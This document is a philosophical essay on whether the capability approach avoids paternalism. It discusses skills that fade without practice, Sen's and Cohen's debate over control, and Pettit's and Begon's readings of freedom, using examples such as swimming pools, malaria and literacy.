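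Cash appears to solve the problem by letting each recipient decide which capabilities matter most, but the government still has to decide how much to give each person. If everyone gets the same amount, a woman who needs an operation to walk will be able to do much less with it than her neighbours, and this kind of inequality was one of Sen's reasons for looking beyond resources. If she gets more than they do, the government has apparently judged that being unable to walk gives someone a claim to extra money, while being unable to afford a Stradivarius does not.

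Carter could reply that the woman should get more because her condition reduces her freedom overall, whatever she would like to do with it. This is a good reply for walking, because someone who can't walk loses access to many other things. It is less convincing for conditions that close off few options but matter enormously to the people who have them, as infertility often does.

Capability theorists also reply that no public policy can avoid selecting what to promote. In *Core Ideas and the Framework*, a chapter of her 2017 book, Robeyns separates the core that all capability theories share from modules that every theory must include but may fill in differently, one of which is the selection of relevant capabilities. Rival theories have to select too. Begon points out that people who would distribute resources usually judge which resources are valuable by what they enable people to do, and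 tend to have typical human goals in mind. That may serve people with unusual goals worse than a list of capabilities would.

The city would still be choosing for its residents if it scrapped the pool and returned the money. If each resident got twenty pounds back, none of them could build a pool with it, so those who wanted to swim would lose out to those who preferred the cash.

This reply addresses the complaint that the city chose at all, but not whether it chose for a good reason. The city might build the pool because many residents want to swim and have nowhere to do it, and the chess player could accept that as a fair use of shared money even though she would have voted for the hall. But if the city builds it because officials think chess players don't know what is good for them, she can fairly call the officials paternalistic, even if they never ask her to swim.

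## The objection that some capabilities have to be built and kept by exercise

Suppose the chess player changes their mind, the whole city agrees that swimming is worth paying for, and the pool opens. A woman next door who has never learned to swim still can't, although entry is free and nobody keeps her out. She will need many hours in the water to learn, and if she then stays away for years, she may lose much of what she learned.

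The central objection to the standard move of promoting capabilities instead of functionings is that people will have some capabilities later only if they exercise the functioning first. To be able to swim in August, the woman has to do some swimming in the spring. Her decision in the spring therefore affects what she is free to do in August, and if the city leaves that decision entirely to her, it can't guarantee that she will be able to swim in August.

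The objection applies only to people who, left to themselves, would practise too little to gain or keep a capability. Most people who learn to swim or read do so willingly. But if a government has promised every citizen a minimum level of the capability, it can keep that promise to those who practise too little only by getting them to practise more, whether by encouragement or by something stronger.

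A defender of the standard move could aim to secure only the opportunity to learn a skill, rather than the skill itself. Someone who can't swim but can take lessons already has the capability to become a swimmer, even if she never takes one. This is a reasonable answer for abilities that people can pick up when they want them. Someone who would like to dance at a wedding in June can start learning in January. But the option of taking lessons doesn't help someone who has just fallen into a river, or who has to sign a tenancy agreement this afternoon and can't read it. The objection is strongest for skills that people need at short notice and can't acquire quickly.

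### What Nussbaum concedes

Nussbaum accepted part of this objection in *Women and Human Development*, where she wrote that exercising a function in childhood is "frequently necessary" to produce the adult capability. She used the point to justify compulsory schooling. In *Creating Capabilities*, she no longer limits it to children. She says the line between internal and combined capabilities is not sharp, because people typically acquire an internal capability through some kind of functioning and may lose it if they have no opportunity to function.

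The loss she mentions comes from a lack of opportunity. If a government bans political speech, citizens who used to argue well in public will get rusty, and the remedy is to lift the ban. But a skill presumably fades just as fast when its owner doesn't bother to use it. A man who was free to speak at town meetings for twenty years but never went is probably as out of practice as a man whom the police kept away. Only the second man was wronged, but both may now be unable to speak up when the council proposes to demolish their street.

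Nussbaum could give the natural liberal reply that the first man had his opportunity and declined it. But that is hard to square with her promise of a threshold level of combined capability, which requires both internal ability and suitable external conditions. An open town meeting provides only the external conditions to a man who has forgotten how to make an argument.

Claassen builds on this by arguing that the need for practice doesn't end with childhood, because people lose skills they don't use. His "capability training" therefore covers adults as well as children. Compulsory schooling is a limited exception to the standard move if the state can make children read for some years and then leave them alone as capable adults. But if the capability needs upkeep, it is much less clear when the state should stop.

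Nussbaum also endorses the idea of "capability security". The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit use this term to argue that a government should give people capabilities they can count on in the future. Nussbaum's examples of insecurity are threats from outside, such as a family that can call in a loan at any moment. But an ability to read that will be gone in ten years for lack of practice isn't secure either, which makes the objection harder to dismiss. Perhaps society has less of a duty to protect people from their own habits than from their relatives, but that would need an argument beyond the idea of security.

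### Capabilities that people learn by doing

Brune thinks the objection undermines Nussbaum's attempt to avoid paternalism by separating capabilities from functionings. He lists capabilities that people learn by doing: reading, writing, arithmetic, making music, dancing, swimming, riding a bicycle, keeping up social relationships, experiencing sexual satisfaction, programming computers, solving legal cases and drafting political programmes. They all have what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called "tacit components", meaning parts of the knowledge that nobody can pass on in words alone. For example, nobody learns to balance on a bicycle from a manual. People have to practise these things, and they do them badly at first.

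Brune concludes from evidence about functional illiteracy that capabilities depend on functionings throughout life, into old age, and not only in childhood. Functional illiteracy is the inability to read and write well enough for everyday purposes. Some functionally illiterate adults never learned, but quite often they learned at school and then lost the skill through long disuse. Brune cites work on a German survey of adult literacy and on unemployed people in Austria.

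The items on his list differ greatly in how they fade. People are said never to forget how to ride a bicycle, but a lawyer who has been away from the courts for fifteen years might well struggle with a case. Arithmetic and friendship may have little in common beyond needing some practice at the start. So the list is good evidence that people must exercise many capabilities to acquire them, but weaker evidence that they must keep exercising all of them.

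Brune ends by dividing capability theorists into two camps. Those who focus on external opportunities end up close to Rawls's list of general-purpose goods. Those who want to develop people's internal abilities will always have to promote functionings as well. This seems basically right, though "promote" can include very mild measures. A reading group with free coffee promotes reading, and few people would object to it.

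### Acquiring, keeping and showing a capability

Brune makes another argument that is easy to confuse with this one. He says that nobody can tell whether a person has developed a capability to a given level without looking at what that person does. For example, an official who wants to know which residents can swim has to see them swim.

Exercise may be necessary to acquire a capability, to keep it, or only to show that one has it. In the first two cases, someone who doesn't practise ends up without the capability. In the third, she has it but others lack the evidence. A strong swimmer who moves to the city and stops going to the pool is just as able to swim as she was before, and an official's ignorance of this gives him no reason to get her to swim for her own good.

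The official may still have a reason to ask for a demonstration. If he is hiring lifeguards, he should make them swim, but he would be doing it to protect the bathers. If he wants to know whether the city is meeting its threshold, he can test a sample of volunteers. He could also rely on what people did in the past, at least for skills that fade slowly. Measuring a capability requires an occasional test, while building or keeping one can take hours of practice every month.

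### What happens to adults' reading and arithmetic

Since Brune wrote, better evidence has appeared on whether adults lose skills they don't use. Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025), in *Age and cognitive skills*, analysed literacy and numeracy tests that 3,263 German adults took twice, about three and a half years apart. Most earlier research on these skills compared people of different ages at a single time. In those comparisons, skills appear to decline from around age thirty, but older people went to different schools in different decades, so the gap might have nothing to do with ageing.

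Testing the same people twice avoids much of this difficulty but creates another. Someone who does badly on the first test through bad luck will probably do better on the second, even if her skills haven't changed. The researchers corrected for this, then combined the changes at each age to estimate how skills change over a whole working life. On average, literacy rose until age 46 and then fell slightly, while numeracy peaked at 41 and then fell more steeply.

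They then divided the 2,497 participants who had jobs by how often each person used each skill at work and at home. The questions covered ordinary activities such as reading letters and emails or calculating prices and budgets. Average skill began to decline in the mid-thirties among people whose use was below the median, but did not decline before 65, the oldest age in the data, among those above it.

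The difference also appears within occupational groups. White-collar workers over 40 who used their skills a lot kept improving, while those who used them little showed no significant change. Blue-collar workers who used their numeracy a lot had no significant loss of it after 40, although their literacy fell. Women's numeracy depended less on use than men's.

Hanushek and colleagues say they have not shown that using skills causes people to keep them. They measured use at the time of the first test, so a later decline can't have caused it, but people who read a lot may differ from people who don't in ways that nobody measured. The results for alcohol show how such differences can mislead. Relatively heavy drinkers also kept their skills better than lighter drinkers, but they used those skills more, and drinking was no longer a significant factor once the analysis took use into account. Some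 unmeasured trait could in principle explain the link between reading and keeping skills in the same way. Settling the matter would take experiments that change how much people practise, like those some researchers have run with AI assistants.

Even if use is the cause, a decline need not take people below a minimum. Average numeracy dropped substantially after age 41 but never fell below its level in the early twenties. A government satisfied with its citizens' arithmetic at 22 would have no reason to worry about the average citizen at 65, only about people who started near the minimum and rarely use numbers. These may be exactly the people a capability theory is meant to protect.

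### How much practice a threshold requires

A small model helps to show what the objection depends on. It is only an illustration, and the numbers do not describe any real skill. Suppose that a person keeps 90 per cent of her skill from one month to the next and gains one unit for every hour of practice:

skill next month = 0.9 × skill now + hours of practice

Suppose the threshold is 20 units. Someone exactly at the threshold loses two units in a month, so she needs two hours of practice a month to stay there. If she stops, she has 18 units after one month, fewer than 11 after six months and fewer than 6 after a year.

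In general, if she keeps a share r of her skill each month, she needs (1 − r) × T hours a month to stay at a threshold T, so the hours required rise with both the threshold and the rate of forgetting.

| Threshold | Monthly practice if she keeps 90 per cent | Monthly practice if she keeps 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| 30 units | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 40 units | 4 hours | 24 minutes |

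A higher threshold also means that more people fall short. Suppose three residents practise for one hour, two and a half hours and five hours a month because their jobs or hobbies require it. If they keep 90 per cent of their skill each month, they settle at 10, 25 and 50 units. The city then needs to worry about one of them if the threshold is 20, and two if it is 30. The resident who practises for five hours needs no encouragement at either threshold, because her ordinary life gives her enough practice. Many people who read all day at work are in her position.

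Nussbaum wants the thresholds to be "ample", and she leaves each nation to set them at a level that is ambitious without being utopian. A government can give people more money without requiring them to do anything more, but a higher threshold for a skill that fades requires them to practise more and gives the government more reason to make sure they do. A theorist can keep this pressure low by choosing a low threshold, but that means promising citizens less.

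The model also implies that forgetting a skill and relearning it takes less practice than never forgetting it. Suppose the woman at 20 units gives up practice for a year and then wants her skill back. She would need about 15 hours of practice in the thirteenth month, whereas keeping the skill up for all thirteen months would have taken 26. This assumes that an hour of cramming is worth as much as any other hour, which is doubtful for real skills, but the basic point would still hold under much more realistic assumptions. The case for steady practice depends on her needing the skill during the year, and she may not need to be able to dance then.

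### Claassen's five categories

Training is one of several reasons a capability theory might have for promoting a functioning. Claassen examined the exceptions Nussbaum had allowed and sorted the reasons into five categories. In the table, the examples for the first four categories are Nussbaum's, and the language example is an added illustration.

| Category | Why the functioning is promoted | Example |
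|---|---|---|
| No capacity for voluntary choice | The person is unable to decide | Protecting the health of someone whose mental impairment prevents them from consenting to treatment |
| Training | People acquire or keep the capability only by exercising it | Compulsory schooling |
| Support of other capabilities | The functioning is needed for other capabilities | Health and safety |
| Voluntary surrender | The person would otherwise give the capability up | A ban on selling oneself into slavery |
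| Participation | A practice exists only while enough people take part | A minority language |

Nussbaum has narrowed her exceptions. Brune reports that in 2000 she was willing to promote functionings that are especially important for developing or maintaining other capabilities, and mentioned health, security and the protection of the environment. By the time of *Creating Capabilities*, she had dropped health and named a single exception to choice, which is that a government may not offer its citizens the option of being humiliated. She imagines a government that gives everyone a penny, which they can pay back in return for respectful treatment, and humiliates those who keep the money. She says this would be unacceptable even if people chose freely.

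The penny fits best under voluntary surrender, though it is an odd case because the rule restrains the government and the citizen doesn't have to do anything. Nussbaum adds that nearly every capability theorist would prohibit slavery, even by voluntary contract. She thinks reasonable people can disagree about selling organs, taking hard drugs and playing dangerous sports, and she would leave most such cases to politics.

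These exceptions do not include training for adults, which is surprising because she says in the same chapter that people can lose internal capabilities. She may think that nearly all adults get enough practice without help from the state. That is probably true of basic literacy for most people in a rich country, but it is a factual assumption, and it is less safe for some capabilities on her list than for others.

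### Why the exceptions may spread

Few people object to deciding for small children or for adults who are unable to decide, and contracts of slavery are rare. Claassen worries about training, support and participation, three categories that he thinks can spread to almost every item on a list of capabilities. Promoting functionings would then stop being exceptional, though he also names three factors that could limit this tendency.

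Training can spread because many entries on Nussbaum's list include a developed ability. People need to be able to read, reason, imagine, form attachments, reflect critically on how to plan their lives, imagine another person's situation and take part effectively in politics. People plausibly learn all of these by doing them. A woman whose father and then husband made every decision for her may find it very hard to plan her own life at fifty, even if nobody now stops her.

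The fact that a capability takes practice does not by itself give a government reason to support it. Whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, Nussbaum's example of an unimportant capability, would presumably take a lot of training, yet no government needs to support it. But if a capability is on the list because it is important, its importance is also a reason to care about the practice that sustains it.

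How far the need for training extends depends on how quickly each ability fades and how much practice ordinary life provides. The German study covers literacy and numeracy, for which both the rate of fading and the amount of practice vary a lot between people. The abilities to plan a life or sympathise with a neighbour may not fade in the same way, because most people use both nearly every week.

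Support can spread because capabilities depend on one another. Health is the clearest case, since people want it for its own sake and also need it to work, travel and take part in politics. Mental health matters in a less visible way. Someone with severe depression may live near the same college and job centre as everyone else but be convinced that there is no point in approaching either. Education has the same double role as health. So people need capabilities to achieve functionings, but they also need some functionings before they can have many of their capabilities.

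This mutual dependence is a good argument for giving everyone a decent start in health and education, but it doesn't show that a government must go on managing how adults live. The functioning that matters is being healthy, and a government can do a lot to promote it by providing clean water and hospitals, without supervising anyone's diet.

Wolff and De-Shalit use a more general term, "fertile functioning", for a functioning that tends to promote other capabilities. Their main example is affiliation, which roughly means living with other people and having good relationships with them. Nussbaum likes the idea but complains that they don't make clear whether the good effect comes from having relationships or from the capability to form them.

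This matters more than she acknowledges, because a government has a reason to promote the functioning only if the functioning is what helps. Sometimes an unused option is enough. Nussbaum observes that owning land can protect a woman from domestic violence and give her a way out of the marriage. The protection may work even if she never leaves, because her husband knows that she could. But a lonely man who could make friends gets no help from them in finding a job until he has made some.

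Brune gives an example of one capability sustaining another in this way. Environmental activists campaign against a road that would destroy a marsh. If they win, they keep the opportunity to live alongside wild animals and plants, which is also on Nussbaum's list. Their political rights would not have saved the marsh if nobody had used them. But a few dozen determined people may be enough to stop a road, and the other residents can stay at home and still enjoy the marsh. Keeping the capability therefore requires political functioning from only some people, which is a much weaker requirement than functioning from everyone.

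Many opportunities consist of doing something with other people, so they depend on others taking part. A choir that needs twenty singers and has exactly twenty will close if one of them leaves. The other nineteen then lose an opportunity, and so does the one who left, because she can no longer change her mind and return. The city isn't acting paternalistically if it pays her to stay for the sake of the other nineteen, but it may be if it pays her because it believes she will regret leaving. Most real policies to keep a practice alive are probably meant mainly to preserve the opportunity for others, so they can do a great deal to promote functionings with rather little paternalism. Claassen, who measures paternalism by the promotion of functionings, would count these policies as paternalistic too.

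### Two capabilities that seem to need little exercise

Nussbaum's list includes security against violent assault under bodily integrity. Training contributes little to this capability. Self-defence classes may help a little, but a person is secure mainly because other people don't attack her, and she doesn't become less secure by failing to practise. Security supports the use of other capabilities, but the police and the courts have to act to provide it, rather than the person herself. Participation does matter to some extent, since streets may be safer when many people use them, and courts can't convict anyone if witnesses refuse to testify. But a state that compels a witness to testify does so to protect the public, not for the witness's own good.

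The same entry also includes being able to move freely from place to place, and someone who hardly ever walks may lose the strength to do so. Nussbaum's entries combine several capabilities in this way, so Claassen's claim is easier to defend for whole entries than for their parts. Almost every entry contains something that people need to practise, but they may not need to practise most of what is in it.

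Play, which covers laughter and recreation, is a separate entry on Nussbaum's list. In defending its place there, she discusses women who come home from a job and then do all the housework and caring. These women lack time. Someone who has not had a free afternoon in thirty years might at first have little idea what to do with one, but she would probably work it out within a few weeks without training.

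A lack of participation looks like a bigger threat, because many games need other players. If a town's bridge club folds, its members can no longer play bridge, but they can take up dominoes and so keep the capability on the list, which is to play in general. A capability described so generally can survive the loss of any one practice, as long as there are others that people enjoy about as much. The last few speakers of a language are in a worse position, because learning another language would not give them anyone to talk to in their own.

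## Whether a capability requires the person's own control

If a government drains the swamps where mosquitoes breed, everyone in the district becomes safer from malaria, including residents who never heard of the plan. Capability theorists want to say that measures like this expand what people can do and be. But the standard argument that promoting capabilities avoids paternalism assumes that people decide whether to use the capabilities they have, and the residents make no such decision. If benefits that other people arrange count as capabilities, a government could promote capabilities without any of the people it helps making a choice.

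### Getting what one would have chosen

Sen does count these benefits. In his view, people are freer once malaria has gone because they now live as they would have chosen to, even though they didn't bring this about themselves. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) he called this "effective freedom". He argues similarly that police officers who keep muggers off the streets serve the liberty of everyone who doesn't want to be mugged, although the officers are in control. Sen accepts that controlling things oneself is part of freedom, but he thinks it is often impossible to give each person full control over her own life.

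This broad reading of freedom affects how Sen judges whole countries. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen 1987) compares national income with life expectancy in 1984. Income per head was $2,340 in South Africa and $360 in Sri Lanka, yet life expectancy at birth was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Sen gives public provision much of the credit for Sri Lanka's higher life expectancy. During the 1940s Sri Lanka introduced free or subsidised food and greatly expanded its medical services, partly to tackle malaria. The death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950.

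Sen describes this as an increase in the freedom to live long. He admits that life expectancy measures what happened to people, not what they were free to do, but he thinks it is a good guide to freedom because people "typically" take the option of a longer life. That assumption is safe for survival, which nearly everybody wants, but it would be much riskier for most other things a government might arrange, such as a job in another town or a place in a care home.

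### Cohen's objection

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen shared Sen's interest in what goods do for people but thought "capability" was the wrong word for it. In *Equality of What?* (1993), he pointed out that people get many benefits without exercising any ability. Babies get nourishment from food that somebody else puts in their mouths, and an adult can get it from a drip. Cohen used the word "midfare" for everything that goods do for people, as distinct from the goods themselves and the satisfaction people take in them. Midfare includes opportunities, what people achieve by using them, and benefits people get without exercising any ability.

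Cohen argued that by calling all of this capability, Sen suggested an "athletic" picture of life in which people do well only through their own efforts. Begon's *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (2015) presents the criticism as a dilemma. If capability theorists credit only what people achieve by their own action, the baby's nourishment adds nothing to how well the baby's life goes, which is hard to believe. If they instead say that people who receive such benefits are freer, "freedom" covers things that the recipients don't control.

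Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended" and that active choice is only one component of living freely, which amounts to accepting the second option. But a farmer who wants rain and gets it seems luckier, but no freer, than a farmer who wants rain and gets a drought. In a 1994 article that Begon quotes, Cohen himself separated two values in a successful exercise of freedom, that the world matches what I want and that I made it match. He thought the second sometimes matters little. That is plausible about malaria, but it gives us a reason to value being healthy without explaining why the healthy person is also freer.

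The defence against paternalism depends on the word "capability". People accept that securing capabilities leaves the choice to each person because they take a capability to be something a person can use or leave unused. That inference fails if a capability can expand because of something the person doesn't control, such as a change in the weather.

### Preferences that decide what happens

In *Capability and Freedom*, Philip Pettit (2001) tries to find a position between active choice and good luck. He starts from a theorem about voting and liberty that Sen published in 1970, which assumes that at least two people are "decisive" about some matters in their personal lives. Philosophers and economists later disagreed about what being decisive involves, and Pettit distinguishes two answers. A person has decisive choice when she chooses and her choice settles what happens. She has decisive preference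 when what happens depends on how she is disposed to choose, whether or not she actually chooses. Sen's unconscious patient has no decisive choice, but she has decisive preference if the doctors follow her known wishes.

Getting what one prefers is not enough for decisive preference. The person must get it because she prefers it, which rules out the farmer, since the rain would have come anyway. Pettit adds two conditions:

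- The preference must be decisive whatever its content. If the patient had wanted the other treatment, she would have got that one. Without this condition, a prisoner could make himself free by learning to like prison.
- The preference must be decisive without depending on anyone's favour. Otherwise a servant could make herself free by learning to flatter her master.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let o(p, f) be what happens when a person prefers p and the people with power over her have attitude f. Her preference is satisfied if

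o(p, f) = p

for the preference and the attitude that happen to exist. It is fully decisive if the equation holds for every p she might have and for every f. Pettit allows that independence from favour comes in degrees, so in practice nobody will satisfy the equation for every possible f.

Malaria control does badly on this test because no single resident's preference is decisive. Almost everyone prefers to live without malaria, but once the government has drained the swamp, the district is free of it whatever any one resident prefers.

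Pettit answers that people in such cases can share control. The police keep the streets safe because citizens generally want safe streets, and if the police stopped, citizens would force them to change. In a democracy, officials are also constrained by campaigners who act on other people's behalf and by laws that apply to the officials themselves. Pettit claims only that such arrangements can approximate freedom, at a modest level and in a collective form. They do nothing for a resident whose preferences differ from her neighbours'. He also declines to defend Sen against the charge of sometimes counting people as free when they get what they want only by luck.

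### The generous ruler

Pettit uses the condition about favour to explain why governments should care about capabilities and not just about how well people are likely to function. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who pays on a whim for food centres, excellent teachers, foreign hospital treatment and subsidised helicopters. His subjects live well and can opt out whenever they like without displeasing him, but Pettit denies that they have the corresponding capabilities, because everything depends on the ruler's continuing goodwill. In a second version, the subjects can make their future more secure by fawning on the ruler and his family, which most readers will find repellent even if it works.

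Pettit thinks this argument is more persuasive than an appeal to people's right to neglect themselves. Critics such as Richard Arneson can dismiss the freedom to go hungry as a luxury, but few people would deny that it matters whether their dinner depends on somebody else's mood.

However, the ruler's subjects suffer from dependence, which is different from paternalism. He never overrides their choices, and he may have no view about whether they choose well. If the problem is dependence, the law could remedy it by guaranteeing good functioning without letting anyone opt out. Pettit replies that an authority able to stop people from opting out could presumably also stop them from opting in, so people would still have to stay in its favour. This does not seem to follow, because an official who fines the parents of truants usually has no power to close the school. A well-designed law could compel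 people to do something and also protect their access to it from any official's whims. The case for letting competent adults opt out therefore still rests on the first condition, that a preference should be decisive whatever its content. Arneson rejects that condition.

### Control as a goal for policy

Begon answers Cohen differently, agreeing that freedom requires control and that being free of malaria is therefore not itself a capability. But she denies that this commits anyone to an athletic picture of well-being. In her view, capabilities are what a just government should aim to provide, and they needn't include everything that makes a life go well. A capability theorist can therefore say that draining the swamp improved people's lives and still hold that policy should aim to give people control over their lives, or at least over the central domains of their lives.

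Begon follows Pettit in holding that people can exercise control through their preferences as well as their choices, so the unconscious patient can still be free. But she is stricter than Sen about help from others. Sen does not distinguish between a disabled woman who can go out whenever she likes because volunteers always help her and one who can do so because her servants must obey her. Begon thinks only the second woman has the capability that policy should aim at, because the volunteers might lose interest and the first woman may feel she has to keep them happy. Begon adds that machines could replace the servants if having servants seems objectionable.

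Begon also thinks people should have some control over which options exist. Suppose a ruler sets up a health service, hands it to an independent body and gives up all power over it. She thinks Pettit would have to call the ruler's subjects free, since they no longer depend on his favour. In her view they still lack an important freedom, because nobody asked them whether they wanted the service.

When people share an environment, no individual can have that sort of control over it without taking it away from everyone else. Begon therefore gives the control to the group, whose members decide together with equal votes, and she calls this power a "collective capability". She compares two vaccines against serious but rarely fatal diseases, both of which work only if most people take them. The first has no side effects, and she thinks a majority may make it compulsory. The second leaves about half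 of those who take it infertile, and she thinks a majority may not make it compulsory, because that would remove many people's control over whether to have children. More generally, she thinks the people affected by a policy should decide on it, but as a group only where it necessarily affects them as a group. Individuals should keep room to control the central parts of their own lives.

One vote among a million gives a person very little control. Begon replies that the purpose of giving people control is to respect them, and that someone who loses a fair vote has not suffered a paternalistic insult. This is right about many votes, but a majority can be paternalistic too. Suppose most residents vote to drain the swamp because they think their careless neighbours will never remember to use mosquito nets. The neighbours had equal votes, and the measure unavoidably affects everyone, but the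 majority has still acted on a low opinion of other people's judgement.

Sen's reading and Begon's differ in how they classify policies against malaria. Begon notes that people in a malarial area can often avoid the disease if they have nets and drugs. If a government hands these out free, each adult gains control over whether to use them. Draining the swamp may save more lives, particularly among small children and people who forget to protect themselves, but it gives individuals nothing to decide. Sen can count both policies as expansions of capability and prefer whichever works better. On Begon's reading, only the nets and drugs expand individual capability directly, while drainage helps indirectly, because healthy people can do more with their lives.

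The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti offers another reply to Cohen, in which freedom is valuable for its effects. She argues that functionings improve a person's life only if she endorses them, and that people are more likely to endorse what they were free to refuse. Begon objects that this protects choice only as long as choice is the best way to produce endorsement. If brainwashing worked better, the reason for letting people choose would disappear. Olsaretti answers that nobody has the information to tell when force would succeed, but an opponent of paternalism will want a stronger assurance.

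### Recording what people did and what else they could have done

In *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that concern for freedom and concern for full information both favour judging people's situations by refined functionings, which he treats as pairs of what someone achieved and what they were able to achieve. He disputes a claim capability theorists often make, that a capability set contains at least as much information as a record of what people achieved, since a person who eats and a person who fasts can have identical capability sets.

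Pairs can separate cases that achievements alone would run together. Suppose that a resident with a free net is reliably protected if she uses it, and that she does. Her pair is

(healthy, {healthy, at risk})

After drainage, the pair is

(healthy, {healthy})

A government that values pairs of option sets and achievements puts some value on a person's health, so it has a reason to encourage people to use the nets. If it forces them to, it removes the option of not using the nets, which makes the result less valuable. How much less depends on how heavily the government weighs the set of options against the achievement, and valuing pairs does not determine those weights.

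The pairs also don't show who made the choice. When Sen describes fasting as choosing not to eat, he includes an act of choice by the person who fasts, but a pair includes only the alternatives. Sen, Pettit and Begon disagree about whether an alternative must be open to the person's own action to belong in the set, or need only be responsive to her preference.

### A letter sent in three ways

Suppose a tenant's heating has broken down, and the landlord will repair it only if he gets a written complaint. In one version, the tenant writes the letter herself. In another, she asks her nephew to write it. In a third, the nephew visits while she is out, finds the flat freezing and writes in her name without asking, because he is sure she would have wanted it. The landlord repairs the heating in all three cases. The readings differ on whether having the letter sent was within her capability.

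| Reading | She writes it | Her nephew writes at her request | Her nephew writes unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own action counts | Yes | Partly, because she did the asking | No |
| Sen's broad reading | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she would have chosen it |
| Pettit's decisive preference | Yes | Yes, if she doesn't depend on his goodwill | Only if he would reliably have held back had she preferred that |
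| Begon's control | Yes | Yes, on the same condition as Pettit's | Doubtful if he could have asked her first |
| Refined functioning | Letter sent, and she could have left it unsent | The same | Letter sent, perhaps with no alternative open to her |

The middle column implies that if the tenant can't write the letter herself and her nephew helps only when he feels like it, she is in the same position as the oil ruler's subjects, though on a very small scale. By Pettit's test, an advice centre with a duty to write for any tenant who asks would give her more of a capability than a devoted nephew does, even if the nephew writes better letters. Few people would think of their families this way, but the test is sensible for public policy, since a government can't assume that every tenant has a relative who will help.

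The tenant's own ability to write also matters, because it makes her less dependent on him. In the second and third versions, she could be unable to write at all and still get her heating repaired. Whether she has "the capability" therefore depends on whether that means being able to get repairs or being able to write letters. The same ambiguity arises with AI assistants that complete tasks for users.

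Now suppose the nephew was wrong. The tenant was two months behind on the rent and had put up with the cold to avoid drawing the landlord's attention. On Sen's reading, the letter she hadn't asked for did not make her freer, although the nephew had good reason to believe it would and could have learned otherwise only by asking her.

### How much protection each reading gives

On the broad reading, people who provide benefits have to judge what others would choose, so the protection against paternalism is only as good as their judgement. A low error rate may not be much comfort, because providers are most likely to guess wrong about people whose wishes differ from what others expect, and these people have the most to fear from paternalism. If a council sends letters on behalf of 1,000 tenants without asking, and 950 of them would have wanted one, it is right 95 per cent of the time but wrong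 about all 50 tenants who had a reason to keep quiet.

The provider must also decide whether to follow the person's actual preferences or corrected ones. The nephew might know that his aunt would say no and still think she would want the letter if she were less timid. Pettit rules out this kind of correction, since he assumes that what a person would choose expresses a disposition she actually has. But the provider would then have to follow preferences shaped by hardship, which Sen is reluctant to do. Correcting those preferences would bring back Sugden's worry about officials who discount people's own values.

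The control reading gives stronger protection against paternalism, because the nephew would normally have to ask. Begon notes that acting on someone's behalf without letting her choose is generally considered paternalistic, as is overriding her choice. But on this reading, many public health measures no longer count directly as expansions of individual capability. Sri Lanka's falling death rate would still show that people's lives had improved. Whether their freedom had grown in Begon's sense would also depend on how much say they had in the programme and what their better health then allowed them to do.

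That drawback seems acceptable, since a government can have good reasons to drain a swamp without claiming that each resident chose it. Mosquitoes carry malaria from one person to the next, so a resident who would rather risk infection also puts her neighbours at risk, and protecting those neighbours is not paternalistic. Measures that benefit only the person who receives them are harder to defend on that ground. For example, a government that has iodine added to salt to prevent deficiency is mainly protecting the people who eat the salt, but it can still leave them in control by letting shops sell plain salt too.

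## Whether the need for exercise justifies requiring it

Iodised salt protects people from iodine deficiency without any effort on their part, but people cannot become literate that way. If a city wants an adult to be able to read in ten years, it may need him to read in the meantime, and some adults do not want to.

Suppose a fifty-year-old man, Frank, learned to read at school but has read very little since. His job doesn't require it, his daughter deals with his letters, and he doesn't miss books or newspapers. He now reads slowly and makes mistakes. He understands that by sixty he may be unable to follow a letter from his landlord, but he doesn't mind. Frank is a hard case for the standard way of avoiding paternalism, which is to promote capabilities instead of functionings, because he has had every opportunity to read and is still losing the ability.

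### The missing premise

An argument for making Frank practise might go like this:

1. Frank will be able to read at sixty only if he practises in his fifties.
2. He will not practise unless the city makes him.
3. Therefore, the city should make him practise.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false. They describe how reading works and what Frank is like, but they give no reason to put his ability to read at sixty ahead of his decision at fifty. The argument needs another premise, that the city must secure Frank's ability to read at sixty whatever he chooses now.

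Most people accept a premise like this for children. A boy who hates his reading lessons has to attend them anyway, because he can't yet judge what he would be giving up. Many people also accept it for slavery contracts, because a man who sold himself at fifty would have no freedom left at sixty. But a slave is in another person's power and can't get out, whereas losing a skill gives nobody the right to command Frank, and he can join a class if he changes his mind.

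It is unclear whether Nussbaum's promise of a threshold includes the missing premise. It does if it means that every adult should be above the threshold at every moment. But it could also mean that every adult should always have a way to get above it, in which case the city keeps its promise to Frank as long as it keeps a class open to him.

### Counting options at one date or over a whole life

Suppose there are only two dates. At the first, a person either practises a skill or doesn't. At the second, someone who practised has eight options and someone who didn't has two. A life is then a pair, made up of what the person did at the first date and the option she took at the second. Someone who is free to choose at the first date can lead any of

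8 + 2 = 10

lives. If the city makes her practise, she can lead only the eight that begin with practice.

Frank's two options might both be among the eight. For example, he could watch football at sixty whether or not he had kept up his reading. These still count as separate lives, because in one he spent his fifties doing exercises he disliked.

| What the city counts | People choose whether to practise | The city requires practice |
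|---|---|---|
| Later options of someone who wants to practise | 8 | 8 |
| Later options of someone who doesn't | 2 | 8 |
| Whole lives open at the first date | 10 | 8 |

If the city measures capability only at the later date, it has a reason to require practice, since that guarantees everyone eight options. If it measures capability over whole lives, the requirement removes two options and adds none. The skill takes the same amount of practice either way, so the reason to be paternalistic comes from measuring capability at a single date.

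Measuring options at the later date also leaves out how many people the requirement restricts. In a city of 1,000 people where 900 would practise anyway, a requirement raises the average number of later options from 7.4 to 8, but it takes the choice not to practise away from all 1,000.

However, counting whole lives doesn't prove that the city should leave Frank alone. If m lives are possible with practice and n without it, freedom gives m + n lives and compulsion gives m. Freedom therefore gives the higher count whenever n is at least one, even if skipping a single five-minute lesson would leave someone with one miserable option for the next fifty years. The count doesn't measure how good the lives are, which is also the main difficulty for Carter's view that freedom is valuable as such. Anyone who defends Frank's choice must therefore add that a life without reading can be worth choosing.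 This seems true of Frank, who has his work, his daughter and his football.

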